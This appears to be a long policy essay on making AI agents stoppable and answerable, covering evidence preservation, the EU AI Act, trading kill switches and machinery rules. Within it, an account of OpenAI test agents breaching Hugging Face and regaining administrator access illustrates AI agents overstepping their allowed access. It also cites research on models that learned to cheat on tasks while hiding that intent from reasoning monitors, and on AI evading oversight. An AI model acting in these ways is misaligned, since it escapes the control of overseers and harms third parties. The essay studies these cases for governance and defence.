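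OpenAI asked the two outside organisations to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the decision not to stop the tests in June and the halt on 19 July. In Bovens's terms, the reviewers were a weak forum, because they could pass judgement but ask only about what OpenAI had agreed to show them.

Public authorities have stronger powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California issued its own subpoena by early October, a day after news that a federal inquiry into several AI developers was likely to escalate. It is less clear whether OpenAI owes anybody money. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions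 about liability, though Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

### The cases side by side

Because both properties vary with the person and the moment, the table lists people at particular times.

| | It was clear who had to answer | Nobody had yet established who had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The person could halt the agent** | Summer Yue, once she reached her computer | Hugging Face, when it cut the intruders off from its own systems on 13 July |
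| **The person could not halt it in time** | Knight Capital in 2012; Summer Yue, while she had only her phone | Hugging Face, as regards the same agents where they were actually running, until 19 July |

To show that the two goals are independent, we need only one case that meets the first but not the second, and one that meets the second but not the first. One could object that the intruders in the Hugging Face example were traceable all along, since OpenAI had logs and Hugging Face's own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. They became answerable in fact once the two companies compared their evidence.

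But Hugging Face did not rely on any of that to stop the agents. If they had belonged to a criminal who had rented computers under a false name and wiped them afterwards, cutting network access would have ended the intrusion just as well, but the victim might never have learned whose agents they were. Hugging Face found out within a week partly because the other party was investigating the same events and admitted what it found.

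Knight Capital is the clearer of the two examples, although its software was far simpler than an AI agent. The firm's identity, losses and duty to the regulator were all plain, but this did not slow the software's orders.

### Finding an agent in order to halt it

One objection to treating the goals separately is that people have to identify an agent before they can halt it at its source. Hugging Face cut the agents off from its systems, but they kept running on OpenAI's computers for another six days, and by 19 July they had moved much further into OpenAI's infrastructure. Hugging Face could do nothing about that because it did not know where they were.

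Stopping an agent requires some knowledge of it, but much less than answering for what it did. Whoever ends a process only has to know which process it is and have access to it. OpenAI's responders knew on 19 July that the trouble came from the ExploitGym tests, which was enough to begin stopping them. They learned about the harm to Hugging Face the following day.

The dependence is practical, and it is strongest for people outside the organisation that runs the agent. An operator can usually find its own agents if it keeps a list of what is running. An outsider such as Hugging Face, or the screw supplier in the furniture case, sees only the agent's actions and has to trace them to their source before it can ask anyone to stop the agent. If the traffic that reached Hugging Face had carried a reliable mark identifying OpenAI as the source, a telephone call on 13 July might have saved most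 of the six days.

The two goals also have a small conceptual link, because an agent is stoppable only if somebody has the authority to halt it. But a person can have the right to halt an agent without having a duty to answer for what it did. Hugging Face was entitled to remove intruders from its own systems and owed nobody an explanation of what OpenAI's agents had been trying to achieve. A security guard who unplugged the furniture company's server on the buyer's instructions would not owe one either.

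### Answering for what nobody could stop

Another objection resembles the argument for a responsibility gap. It may seem unfair to make anyone answer for an agent that nobody could stop. If it is unfair, answerability requires stoppability.

A firm may be able to prevent harm even if it can't stop it midway. Knight Capital could not halt its orders in time, but it could have checked the server and retested the code beforehand. The SEC faulted it for inadequate safeguards and reviews, which were within its control well before the market opened. The engineer in Königs's example, who launches a vehicle she can no longer control, is to blame for much the same reason. If being unable to stop a system were an excuse, a firm could escape blame by designing it without an off switch.

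The objection succeeds for people who had no control at any stage, such as the night supervisor in the furniture case. It would be unfair to blame her for the orders, though the finance director could still ask her what she saw and whom she told. The tracing condition does not require even the person who is to be responsible to have a button that stops the system at any moment.

So blame depends conceptually on having had some control at some time, but answerability does not depend in this way on the power to halt an agent while it is running.

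If anything, being able to stop an agent gives people more to answer for. OpenAI's staff were apparently able to halt the tests on 27 June, so they can fairly be asked why they did not. They may have had decent reasons. They could not know what would follow, and a company that abandoned its tests after every odd alert would finish very few. Since then, OpenAI has changed its default for the most severe alerts, and it now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The June alert was genuine, so if it had counted as severe enough, staff would have been expected to pause under this rule, and anyone who carried on would have had to justify departing from it.

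### Knowing that a stop has worked

The last objection is that nobody can verify a stop without records. OpenAI's own clean-up supports this. By 23 July, staff reported having shut down everything that used the main model's family. Six days later they found another version handling a little traffic and shut that down too. In between, anyone relying on the report would have believed the stop was complete.

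That leftover version was running whether or not anybody knew about it, so a stop can succeed or fail without a record. To know whether a stop worked, people mostly need evidence of what is running now. A live list of every running agent would have exposed the leftover version at once, even if it kept no history. People could not have learned what was still running on 23 July from even a perfect history of what the agents did on 11 July.

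After a break-in, though, responders also need a history of what the agents did. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 file stores that the agents had used for messages. To do this, they had to work out what the agents had changed. Missing something was a real risk, since on 19 July agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Ending every process would not have prevented this, because the next agent could still have used that material.

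In practice, stopping an agent therefore depends much more on a history of its actions when the agent can alter the systems around it than when it is simple. Yue needed no history to stop OpenClaw's deletions, because killing every process on one computer ended them. OpenAI had to search its infrastructure for traces of hundreds of agents, and it rebuilt some systems because removing the known changes was not enough to make those systems trustworthy.

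Before anything goes wrong, a customer or regulator may reasonably want evidence that an agent can be stopped, such as records of drills showing when the operator last tried to halt it, how long that took and whether anything kept running. An operator could supply all of this and still keep no record of what the agent does for its users in ordinary use.

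## Where the two goals conflict and where one mechanism serves both

Ending an agent's process is often the quickest way to stop it, but doing so can also erase what the agent was working on. Even an operator with a tested off switch and careful records may lose its best evidence by using the switch. The goals also conflict in how people and models respond to blame, and in how long it is safe to keep the data an investigator would want.

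### Halting without losing the evidence

A running agent holds some information only temporarily, including the text its model is working with, its open sessions on outside websites, unanswered requests, and log entries that the harness has not yet saved. If the vendor's engineer ends the purchasing agent's process at 2 a.m., she may lose all of it. The finance director would still have the suppliers' order books, but perhaps not the message in which the order changed from 300 screws to 300 boxes.

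*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) tells system administrators responding to an intrusion not to shut a machine down until they have collected the evidence. They should collect the evidence that will disappear soonest first, starting with memory, then temporary files, then disks. The intruder may have altered the shutdown procedure so that it destroys evidence, and disconnecting the machine from the network may trigger a program that wipes it.

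An engineer who followed this advice literally would let the purchasing agent keep ordering while she copied its files. At $500 a minute, the agent would spend $5,000 during ten minutes of copying. If it were attacking another company's systems, even a one-minute delay might be too long. Brezinski and Killalea do not insist that anyone follow their guidelines rigidly, and nobody should wait for a complete copy while serious harm continues.

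The 2012 incident-handling guide from NIST, the US standards agency, puts evidence gathering in the same stage as containing the damage. Saylor Academy's *NIST SP 800-61* reprints that guide, which NIST replaced in 2025 with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. The older arrangement is still a sensible way to plan how to stop an AI agent, because whoever contains the damage may be the last person to see the evidence intact.

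The best remedy is to suspend the agent before ending it. A suspended process can't act, but its memory stays in place and can be copied. Copying is quicker for an agent than for most software because much of what matters is text, and a million tokens take up only a few megabytes. Suspension doesn't preserve everything, since a supplier's website may close an idle session, and sub-agents on other machines need suspending too. The harness should therefore also send its log to a separate machine throughout the run, so that a halt risks losing only the last few seconds. Together, these two measures almost eliminate the conflict.

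Repairs can destroy more evidence than the halt does. Brezinski and Killalea complained in 2002 that reinstalling a system had become much quicker while preserving evidence had not. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders had to remove accounts and rebuild systems that were also evidence of what the company's agents had done. Responders can avoid much of the loss by copying each system before cleaning it.

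### What Article 73(6) restricts

The EU's AI Act regulates such changes after serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Systems that help run power networks or assess people's credit can count as high-risk, but the purchasing agent probably would not.

Paragraph 6 of *Article 73*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires a system's provider to investigate a serious incident without delay after reporting it, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider must inform the authorities before the investigation alters the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes.

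This wording restricts investigations and does not mention emergency halts. It also requires the provider to inform the authorities, but not to wait for their permission. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the rule more broadly, to cover any change that could impair the authorities' assessment. Its examples include changing the configuration of a component involved in the incident, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

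Read strictly, the draft might require an engineer to notify an authority before revoking an agent's credentials, because revoking them changes the agent's configuration. That reading would be odd, since it would require harm to continue in the meantime under a law that demands corrective action. In practice, a provider can largely avoid the problem by suspending the system, saving its state and sending a short notice before any repairs. The notice can be short because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report.

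The duty can also pass to the company using the system. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), under the draft a deployer should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours and take on the provider's obligations if the provider cannot be reached. A hospital that halted a vendor's system and could not reach the vendor could have to preserve evidence inside software it did not build. It would need a stop mechanism that saves the evidence automatically.

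### When holding the stop brings blame

A person who can stop an agent can be blamed for not doing so, and she may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system she had little control over. Companies run a similar risk, because whoever controls a system is often liable for what it does. A vendor might choose not to offer a remote stop so that customers couldn't complain that it reacted too slowly, and to save the cost of night staff. These are possible reasons, and they don't show how many vendors act on them.

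Blame can also distort how people use a stop they have. Suppose the night supervisor now has a key. If she fails to halt a runaway agent at 2 a.m., the company loses $150,000. If she halts an agent that is working properly, the parts arrive late and the company loses $10,000. Halting is worthwhile for the company if the chance of a runaway exceeds 10,000/160,000, or about 6%.

The supervisor's stakes may differ from the company's. If her manager would reprimand her equally for a false alarm and a missed runaway, she is safer halting the agent only when she thinks the chance of a runaway is above 50%. At 30%, she would leave it running, although that would cost the company $45,000 on average and halting it would cost $7,000. If her manager punished only missed runaways, she might halt the agent at the slightest doubt. Halting it at a 1% chance of a runaway would save the company $1,500 on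 average and cost it $9,900.

One remedy is to assign the job in advance and equip people to do it. The code of practice interpreted in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) takes this approach. It has providers of general-purpose AI assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage a balanced attitude to risk.

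The code does not cover the furniture company, but the company could borrow the idea by telling the supervisor to halt the agent whenever she sees more than five orders in an hour, and recording that she will not be at fault if the alarm turns out to be false. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts similarly means that the person who pauses is following a policy. To discourage vendors from avoiding the job altogether, customers and regulators can hold them responsible for having no way to stop an agent as well as for failing to use one. The SEC did much the same when it faulted Knight Capital's safeguards.

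Software cannot remove this conflict, since it comes from how people assign blame. It can reduce it by making false alarms cheaper.

### When punishment spoils the record

People who expect blame may write less down, and training can have a similar effect on a model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls one version of this "monitor pressure" and credits it to Baker and colleagues. In 2025 they had a second model read the written reasoning of a model in training, and penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model eventually learned to keep cheating without writing about it, so its reasoning was no longer reliable evidence of what it was doing.

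A halt can also act as a penalty. Suppose a laboratory ends a training run whenever a monitor flags something alarming in the agent's reasoning. The halted run earns less reward, so training favours reasoning that the monitor won't flag. Leaving halted runs out of the training data would reduce this pressure but not remove it, because runs in which the agent cheated without revealing it in its reasoning would stay in the data and keep their reward. It would be better to use the monitor's findings to correct the task, for instance by closing the loophole that let the agent earn reward by cheating.

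But avoiding penalties does not guarantee honest reasoning. The same model writes both the reasoning and the final answer, so rewards for the answer can change the reasoning too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists this as another possible cause of the problem, along with graders that see the reasoning by accident and models that reason internally instead of in text. Its own experiments concern rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted.

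In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that readable reasoning might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affected it. More recent evidence supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture help models reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

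The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, similarly reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening in the models it tests before release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

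Training may also improve the record. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The method uses no monitor that the model could learn to deceive. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful, one through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

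But reasoning can predict an action without explaining it. "I will now order 300 boxes" predicts the purchasing agent's order but doesn't reveal that the catalogue was misread. Experts also disagree on whether honesty learned in training will last in ordinary use, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews.

This conflict is unavoidable as long as developers train a model on a record that the model writes. It is much weaker for records that the harness writes, because training the model does not change what the harness puts in the log. An agent might still learn to act through channels that the harness doesn't record, so the developer has to close those. The finance director could then rely on the log to establish what the agent ordered, even if the agent's stated reasons became less trustworthy.

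### Evidence that is dangerous to keep

An investigator may want the exact model that caused an accident, to replay the run and test explanations. Keeping the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) makes this possible, but somebody could steal them or run the model again by mistake. An agent's saved memory carries a similar risk, as did the material that earlier agents left behind at OpenAI in July. If hidden instructions on a catalogue page had misled the purchasing agent, restoring its memory from a backup could restore the instructions too.

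Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, expects that future systems might store memories in forms people cannot easily read, or keep changing their weights while in use. Investigators would then find it harder to separate the evidence from the hazard. They can read a text memory without running the agent, but might have to run a model to find out what it had learned.

Operators can make most evidence safer without destroying it. They can cancel every password that appears in a log and leave the entry intact. They can store weights and memories offline, encrypted, with two people needed to unlock them. Brezinski and Killalea recommend severely limiting who can reach the evidence, recording everyone who handles it, and detecting unauthorised access. They also tell investigators to work on a second copy. But these precautions cannot make a dangerous model harmless, because investigators need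 it to work as it did during the incident, so somebody eventually has to decide whether it is still worth keeping.

Detailed logs also contain information about people. The buyer's messages might mention a colleague's illness, for example, and the times of her instructions show when she works. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Brezinski and Killalea's guidelines advise investigators who are in doubt to collect too much rather than too little, but also not to intrude on people's privacy without strong justification.

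act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a duty to keep incident documentation for at least five years. That is a reason to keep the records of an incident, but not to keep every conversation in case one occurs. The furniture company could store the basic facts of each order for as long as its accountants need them, delete the full text of instructions after 60 days, and suspend deletion for any run under investigation. It would sometimes lose text that mattered, since people may notice a mistake only after 60 days. Keeping the text longer would preserve evidence of more mistakes but reduce privacy, a tradeoff that engineering cannot remove.

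Deleting one entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain, which makes lawful deletion look like tampering. The harness can instead store personal details separately and put only their hash in the chain. When somebody deletes the details, the hash remains and the chain can still be verified. The harness should compute each hash from the details and a random number, and delete the number along with the details. Otherwise, an outsider could recover a name by hashing likely names until one matched.

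### One checkpoint for refusing and recording

Stopping an agent and investigating it both begin with knowing what it is doing. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect worrying behaviour and trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. Taylor and colleagues' definition of oversight includes both tracking agents in use and understanding incidents afterwards. The most direct way to serve both goals is a checkpoint in the harness, like Aegis, that screens and records every action.

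If the harness records an order only after sending it, a crash in between leaves a purchase with no record. If it records the order first, the log may contain a purchase that never happened. The harness can avoid both problems by making one entry just before it sends the order and another when the supplier replies. After a halt, the log also helps with the stop itself by showing the engineer which orders have only one entry. Those orders need checking because they may be on their way.

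The operator also has to decide what happens when recording fails. A checkpoint that blocks any action it can't record guarantees a complete log of what passes through it, but a full disk would halt all purchasing. That halt is reasonable for $3,000 screw orders but would be dangerous for an agent that adjusts a hospital's oxygen supply, where a recording failure should trigger a switch to a safe backup instead.

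Using one mechanism for both jobs also means that a single fault can disable both. If a stop control and a separate recorder each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, both will fail together once in 10,000 times. If a single checkpoint replaces them and fails 1% of the time, the company loses both functions once in 100 times. An attacker who controlled the checkpoint could let an order through and leave it out of the log. The company should therefore have a way to revoke the agent's credentials that bypasses the checkpoint, and should keep its own copy of the log's latest hash.

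### A stop that saves its evidence

Suppose that before Monday night, the furniture company and its vendor give the supervisor a key, make the checkpoint cover the main agent and its three sub-agents, and set the harness to copy its log to another machine. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | Evidence saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00.00 a.m. | The supervisor presses stop, and the checkpoint refuses all new orders | Who pressed it and when |
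| 2.00.01 | The harness suspends all four agents and revokes their permission to buy | Their memory, still in place |
| 2.00.05 | The harness copies their text, instructions, settings and model version | A copy, with its hash sent to the company |
| 2.00.30 | The harness lists orders that have no reply from a supplier | One order that may be on its way |
| 2.02 | The harness ends the four processes | The copy and the log |
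| By 5.30 | A manager saves the catalogue pages and order confirmations, then cancels the orders | The suppliers' records as they stood that night |

The checkpoint blocks further orders before anyone copies the evidence, so saving it does not prolong the spending. The manager saves the suppliers' pages before cancelling the orders because a cancellation may change what the pages show, and because a supplier might correct its catalogue the next day. She uses her own login, since the agent's no longer works.

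The copy may lack the model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries of a model's reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. The vendor should therefore ask the laboratory that night to preserve whatever it holds, before any routine deletion.

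The copy is also useful if the supervisor was wrong. The buyer can check it at 7 a.m. and let the agent continue from where it stopped instead of restarting the job. If this cuts the cost of a false alarm from $10,000 to $1,000, halting the agent becomes worthwhile for the company whenever the chance of a runaway is above about 0.7%, so the supervisor can reasonably act on a much weaker suspicion.

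## What binding rules require: a stop, a record or both

A company could build a stop that also saves evidence, even if no law required it. The table shows what binding rules require, with the same four questions applied in every row. The last row covers voluntary provisions from Singapore.

| Rule | Must somebody be able to halt the system? | What must companies record, and for how long? | Must they name a responsible person? | Who must comply, and from when? |
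|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, the people assigned to oversee it | Automatic logs, at least six months | They must assign overseers but need not publish names | Suppliers and users of the system, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | No | Technical documents and serious incidents | No, though a voluntary code has them allocate roles | Model developers, from 2 August 2025 |
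| EU algorithmic trading (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) | Yes, the trading firm | Every order by high-frequency firms, five years | Yes, for each algorithm | Investment firms, from 3 January 2018 |
| US market access rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | Software must block orders that exceed set limits | A description of the controls | The chief executive certifies the controls each year | Brokers with access to exchanges, from 2011 |
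| US consolidated audit trail | No | Every order from start to finish, at least five years | The firm and customer behind each order | Exchanges, from November 2018; brokers, in stages from 2020 |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Yes, with exceptions | Safety decisions of self-changing systems, one year; safety software versions, five years | No | Manufacturers, from 20 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Yes, the driver | When the system was driving, until newer entries overwrite the data | No | Car makers seeking approval, from January 2021 |
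| California's SB 53 | No | Safety plans and incident reports; unredacted originals, five years | No | Frontier developers, from 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Safety plans and incident reports | No | Large frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures and Cybersecurity Law | Providers must stop illegal output and cut off offending users | Network logs, at least six months | Yes, a head of cybersecurity | Network operators, from June 2017; public AI services, from August 2023 |
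| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No explicit duty, but a person must supervise high-impact systems | Documents on safety measures, five years | A supervisor | AI businesses, from 22 January 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Recommended | Traceable actions recommended | Recommended | Nobody; published in January 2026 |

Every binding regime in the table that requires a stop also requires some kind of record. But the EU's duties for general-purpose models, the US audit trail, and the laws of California, New York and South Korea require records or reports without expressly requiring a stop.

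Binding rules require a way to stop software mainly where it moves money or heavy objects. Stopping has a fairly clear meaning there, since a firm can cancel an order and a factory can cut the power to a robot arm. It is less clear what stopping a general-purpose model would involve when thousands of customers use it for different tasks. That may partly explain why laws for developers of such models rely on documents and reports. Politics has also played a part, as when California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully.

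### A stop button and six months of logs

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Under the Act, the provider is whoever supplies a system, and the deployer is whoever uses it in their work. In the furniture case, the vendor would be the provider and the company would be the deployer.

The AI Act, as amended in July, sets out the main duties (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, a copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

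This covers most of what makes an agent stoppable, but the article sets no time limit and does not mention sub-agents, credentials or orders already sent. A regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if sub-agents keep running after the overseer presses the stop button, but the provider would have to infer that.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would address the night supervisor's problem, at least for a high-risk system, because a company could not leave the job to whoever was on duty. The article creates both a power and a duty to stop the system. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

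Relying on the agent's cooperation may not be enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that language models learn from text containing many examples of people, organisations and AI systems evading oversight. An agent may therefore do the same even when its instructions clearly forbid it. A provider whose stop button only sends the model a message would struggle to show that the button works, so connecting it to a stop mechanism outside the model would be safer.

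*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) objects more broadly that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because people buy agents to work without much supervision. A stop button is indeed of little use if nobody is awake to press it. But the Act also requires oversight to match the system's autonomy and risks, so a provider could reasonably conclude that an agent working overnight needs automatic limits as well as a button.

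Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

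Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. Suppose an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant in January 2028, and she learns in September that it rejected other people like her. The employer might have deleted the log of her application by then. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so the authorities could still read how the system was designed to work but have no record of what it did to her. These articles give the authorities access to the logs, but they give her no right to them.

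Finding out who gave an instruction is not one of the three purposes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that, for high-risk agents, reconstructing the chain of authorisation becomes a legal obligation. That goes a little further than the Act, which requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. If an agent passes work to sub-agents, a log that omits the chain may well fall short of that requirement, but no court has decided this yet. The paper has better support for its observation that the Act prescribes outcomes and leaves the technical design to companies.

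The Act explicitly requires logs to record who was involved only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These logs must show who verified each result, and normally at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents. They normally have 15 days from learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article limits the changes they can make to the system before they inform the authorities.

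Companies have little official guidance on the details. The European standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for technical standards on high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026. They published the first standard, on quality management, that month. The standard on logging and human oversight is still being prepared.

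### The agents that fall outside

Probably none of these duties would apply to the purchasing agent. Most agents are AI systems under the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk only if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose falls within one of eight listed areas. Buying screws for a furniture company does not fall within any of those areas.

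The AI Act would not require the vendor of an agent that runs a vending machine to supply a stop button or keep a log. Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that in a later version of the experiment, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A business could lose far more to a similar agent.

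It is less clear whether general office assistants count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft treats complex and agentic systems as a whole, so a provider can't avoid the rules by dividing one agent into several harmless-looking parts.

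These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the final version keeps this approach, many vendors can either build in the stop and the logs or restrict what they sell. Some will prefer the restriction, and a customer who ignores it then takes on the duties. If the furniture company reconfigured its purchasing agent to choose between job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor would normally have to supply technical information and access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system.

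The EU AI Act's stop and logging duties do not apply yet, even to high-risk agents. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to systems classed as high-risk because of product safety law. The first group's original date was 2 August 2026, but late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities made that impractical, according to the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

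Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change when that chapter starts to apply. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Systems already on sale by the new dates get a further exemption. For example, a vendor that sells the first copy of a hiring agent in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without a stop button or logs until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, so the exemption may not last long for an agent that is regularly updated. A vendor that wanted to keep the exemption would have a reason to avoid significant improvements. If the system is intended for public authorities, the provider and the authority must comply by August 2030 in any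 case.

### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of all such models must prepare technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on them. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

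None of this requires a developer to be able to halt a model or to log what agents built on it do. The code of practice for these duties comes closer. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that developers must always assess four risks, including loss of control, and test models with the tools an agent would use. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it. But that is a decision about release, so a company could follow the code carefully and still have no quick way to stop an agent already running.

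The code is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following it creates a presumption that the developer complies with the Act, but the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation says that codes do not have this effect. Developers can still rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's study of the code says that developers have to describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility for risk. This gives a regulator somebody to question, though the framework may identify that person only by job title.

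The duties mostly apply to models that a developer places on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use does not affect people's rights.

All three conditions have to hold, so a laboratory could not claim this exclusion for an internal model that runs its customer service. An agent that helps researchers write code for the next commercial model is harder to classify. Someone could argue that the agent's work is essential to a product the laboratory sells, but the laboratory could reply that the work is still research and development.

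The agent that reached the internet from OpenAI's training environment in September 2026 ran on a model the company then abandoned. On the most natural reading, these duties never applied to that model. The code also calls for developers to assess risks while developing a model that later goes on sale, but nobody knows in advance which models will be sold. This leaves a gap during development, when a laboratory understands a new model least.

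High-risk systems are different, because the Act covers a company that builds one for its own use. An employer that made its own hiring agent would need a way to stop it and a log, even if it never sold a copy.

### Why traders need both

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. An automatic five-second pause in one important futures market helped end the fall. US regulators then took almost five months to publish a full account, partly because no single set of records covered every market. Halting the crash and explaining it were different problems, and regulators wrote separate rules for each.

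The SEC's market access rule, adopted later that year, deals with prevention. A broker must have automatic controls that reject orders above set credit or capital limits and orders that look like mistakes. The broker must manage these controls directly and exclusively, so it cannot leave them to a customer. The rule does not mention an emergency stop button.

The consolidated audit trail, which the SEC ordered in 2012, helps regulators explain trading activity but cannot stop it. Brokers and exchanges report each time an order is placed, changed, passed on, cancelled or carried out, and link the order to the customer behind it. Regulators can then follow one order across several firms.

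Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires both a stop and a record. An investment firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of the unexecuted orders it has sent to any trading venue, an ability the regulation calls "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

This is the clearest legal example of a stop that depends on attribution. Without records showing which algorithm sent each order, a firm would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty algorithm. Compliance staff must also have access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

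The regulation's stop cancels orders that have already left the firm, a step Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention. Cancelling them does not by itself keep the algorithm from sending more; other articles address this. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Alerts from real-time monitoring must arrive within five seconds of the event. By comparison, OpenAI's alert in September took about 12 minutes.

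An equivalent rule for purchasing could make the agent pause after, say, five similar orders. The agent would have stopped at about 11.30 p.m., after spending $15,000, and the buyer could have resumed it in the morning. The furniture company is free to set such a limit, but only trading firms are required to.

### Machines and cars

The EU's new Machinery Regulation keeps a long-standing requirement that most machines have at least one emergency stop, which must work whatever mode the machine is in. Hand-held machines are exempt, as are machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse trucks, must also let a supervisor stop and start them remotely or move them to a safe position.

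If a machine's control system changes its own behaviour as it learns, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. A separate log of safety software versions and interventions must be kept for five years. Both records are meant to let an authority check that the machine complies with the regulation. The data might also be very useful to an injured worker's lawyer, although the rule is not intended for that purpose.

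The 2026 amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime to avoid overlapping requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent AI rules to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUR-Lex lists the AI Act provisions these rules must reflect, including the articles on stops, logs and incident reports but not Article 26, which requires deployers to assign trained overseers. Unless the Commission or another law fills the gap, a factory may have to buy a robot with a stop button but have no AI-specific duty to assign someone to use it. General workplace safety law would cover some of this.

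UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane and distance by themselves on motorways. It applies in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. The driver must be able to take over at any time by steering or braking. If the car needs the driver to take over and the driver doesn't respond for at least ten seconds, the car must bring itself to a controlled stop.

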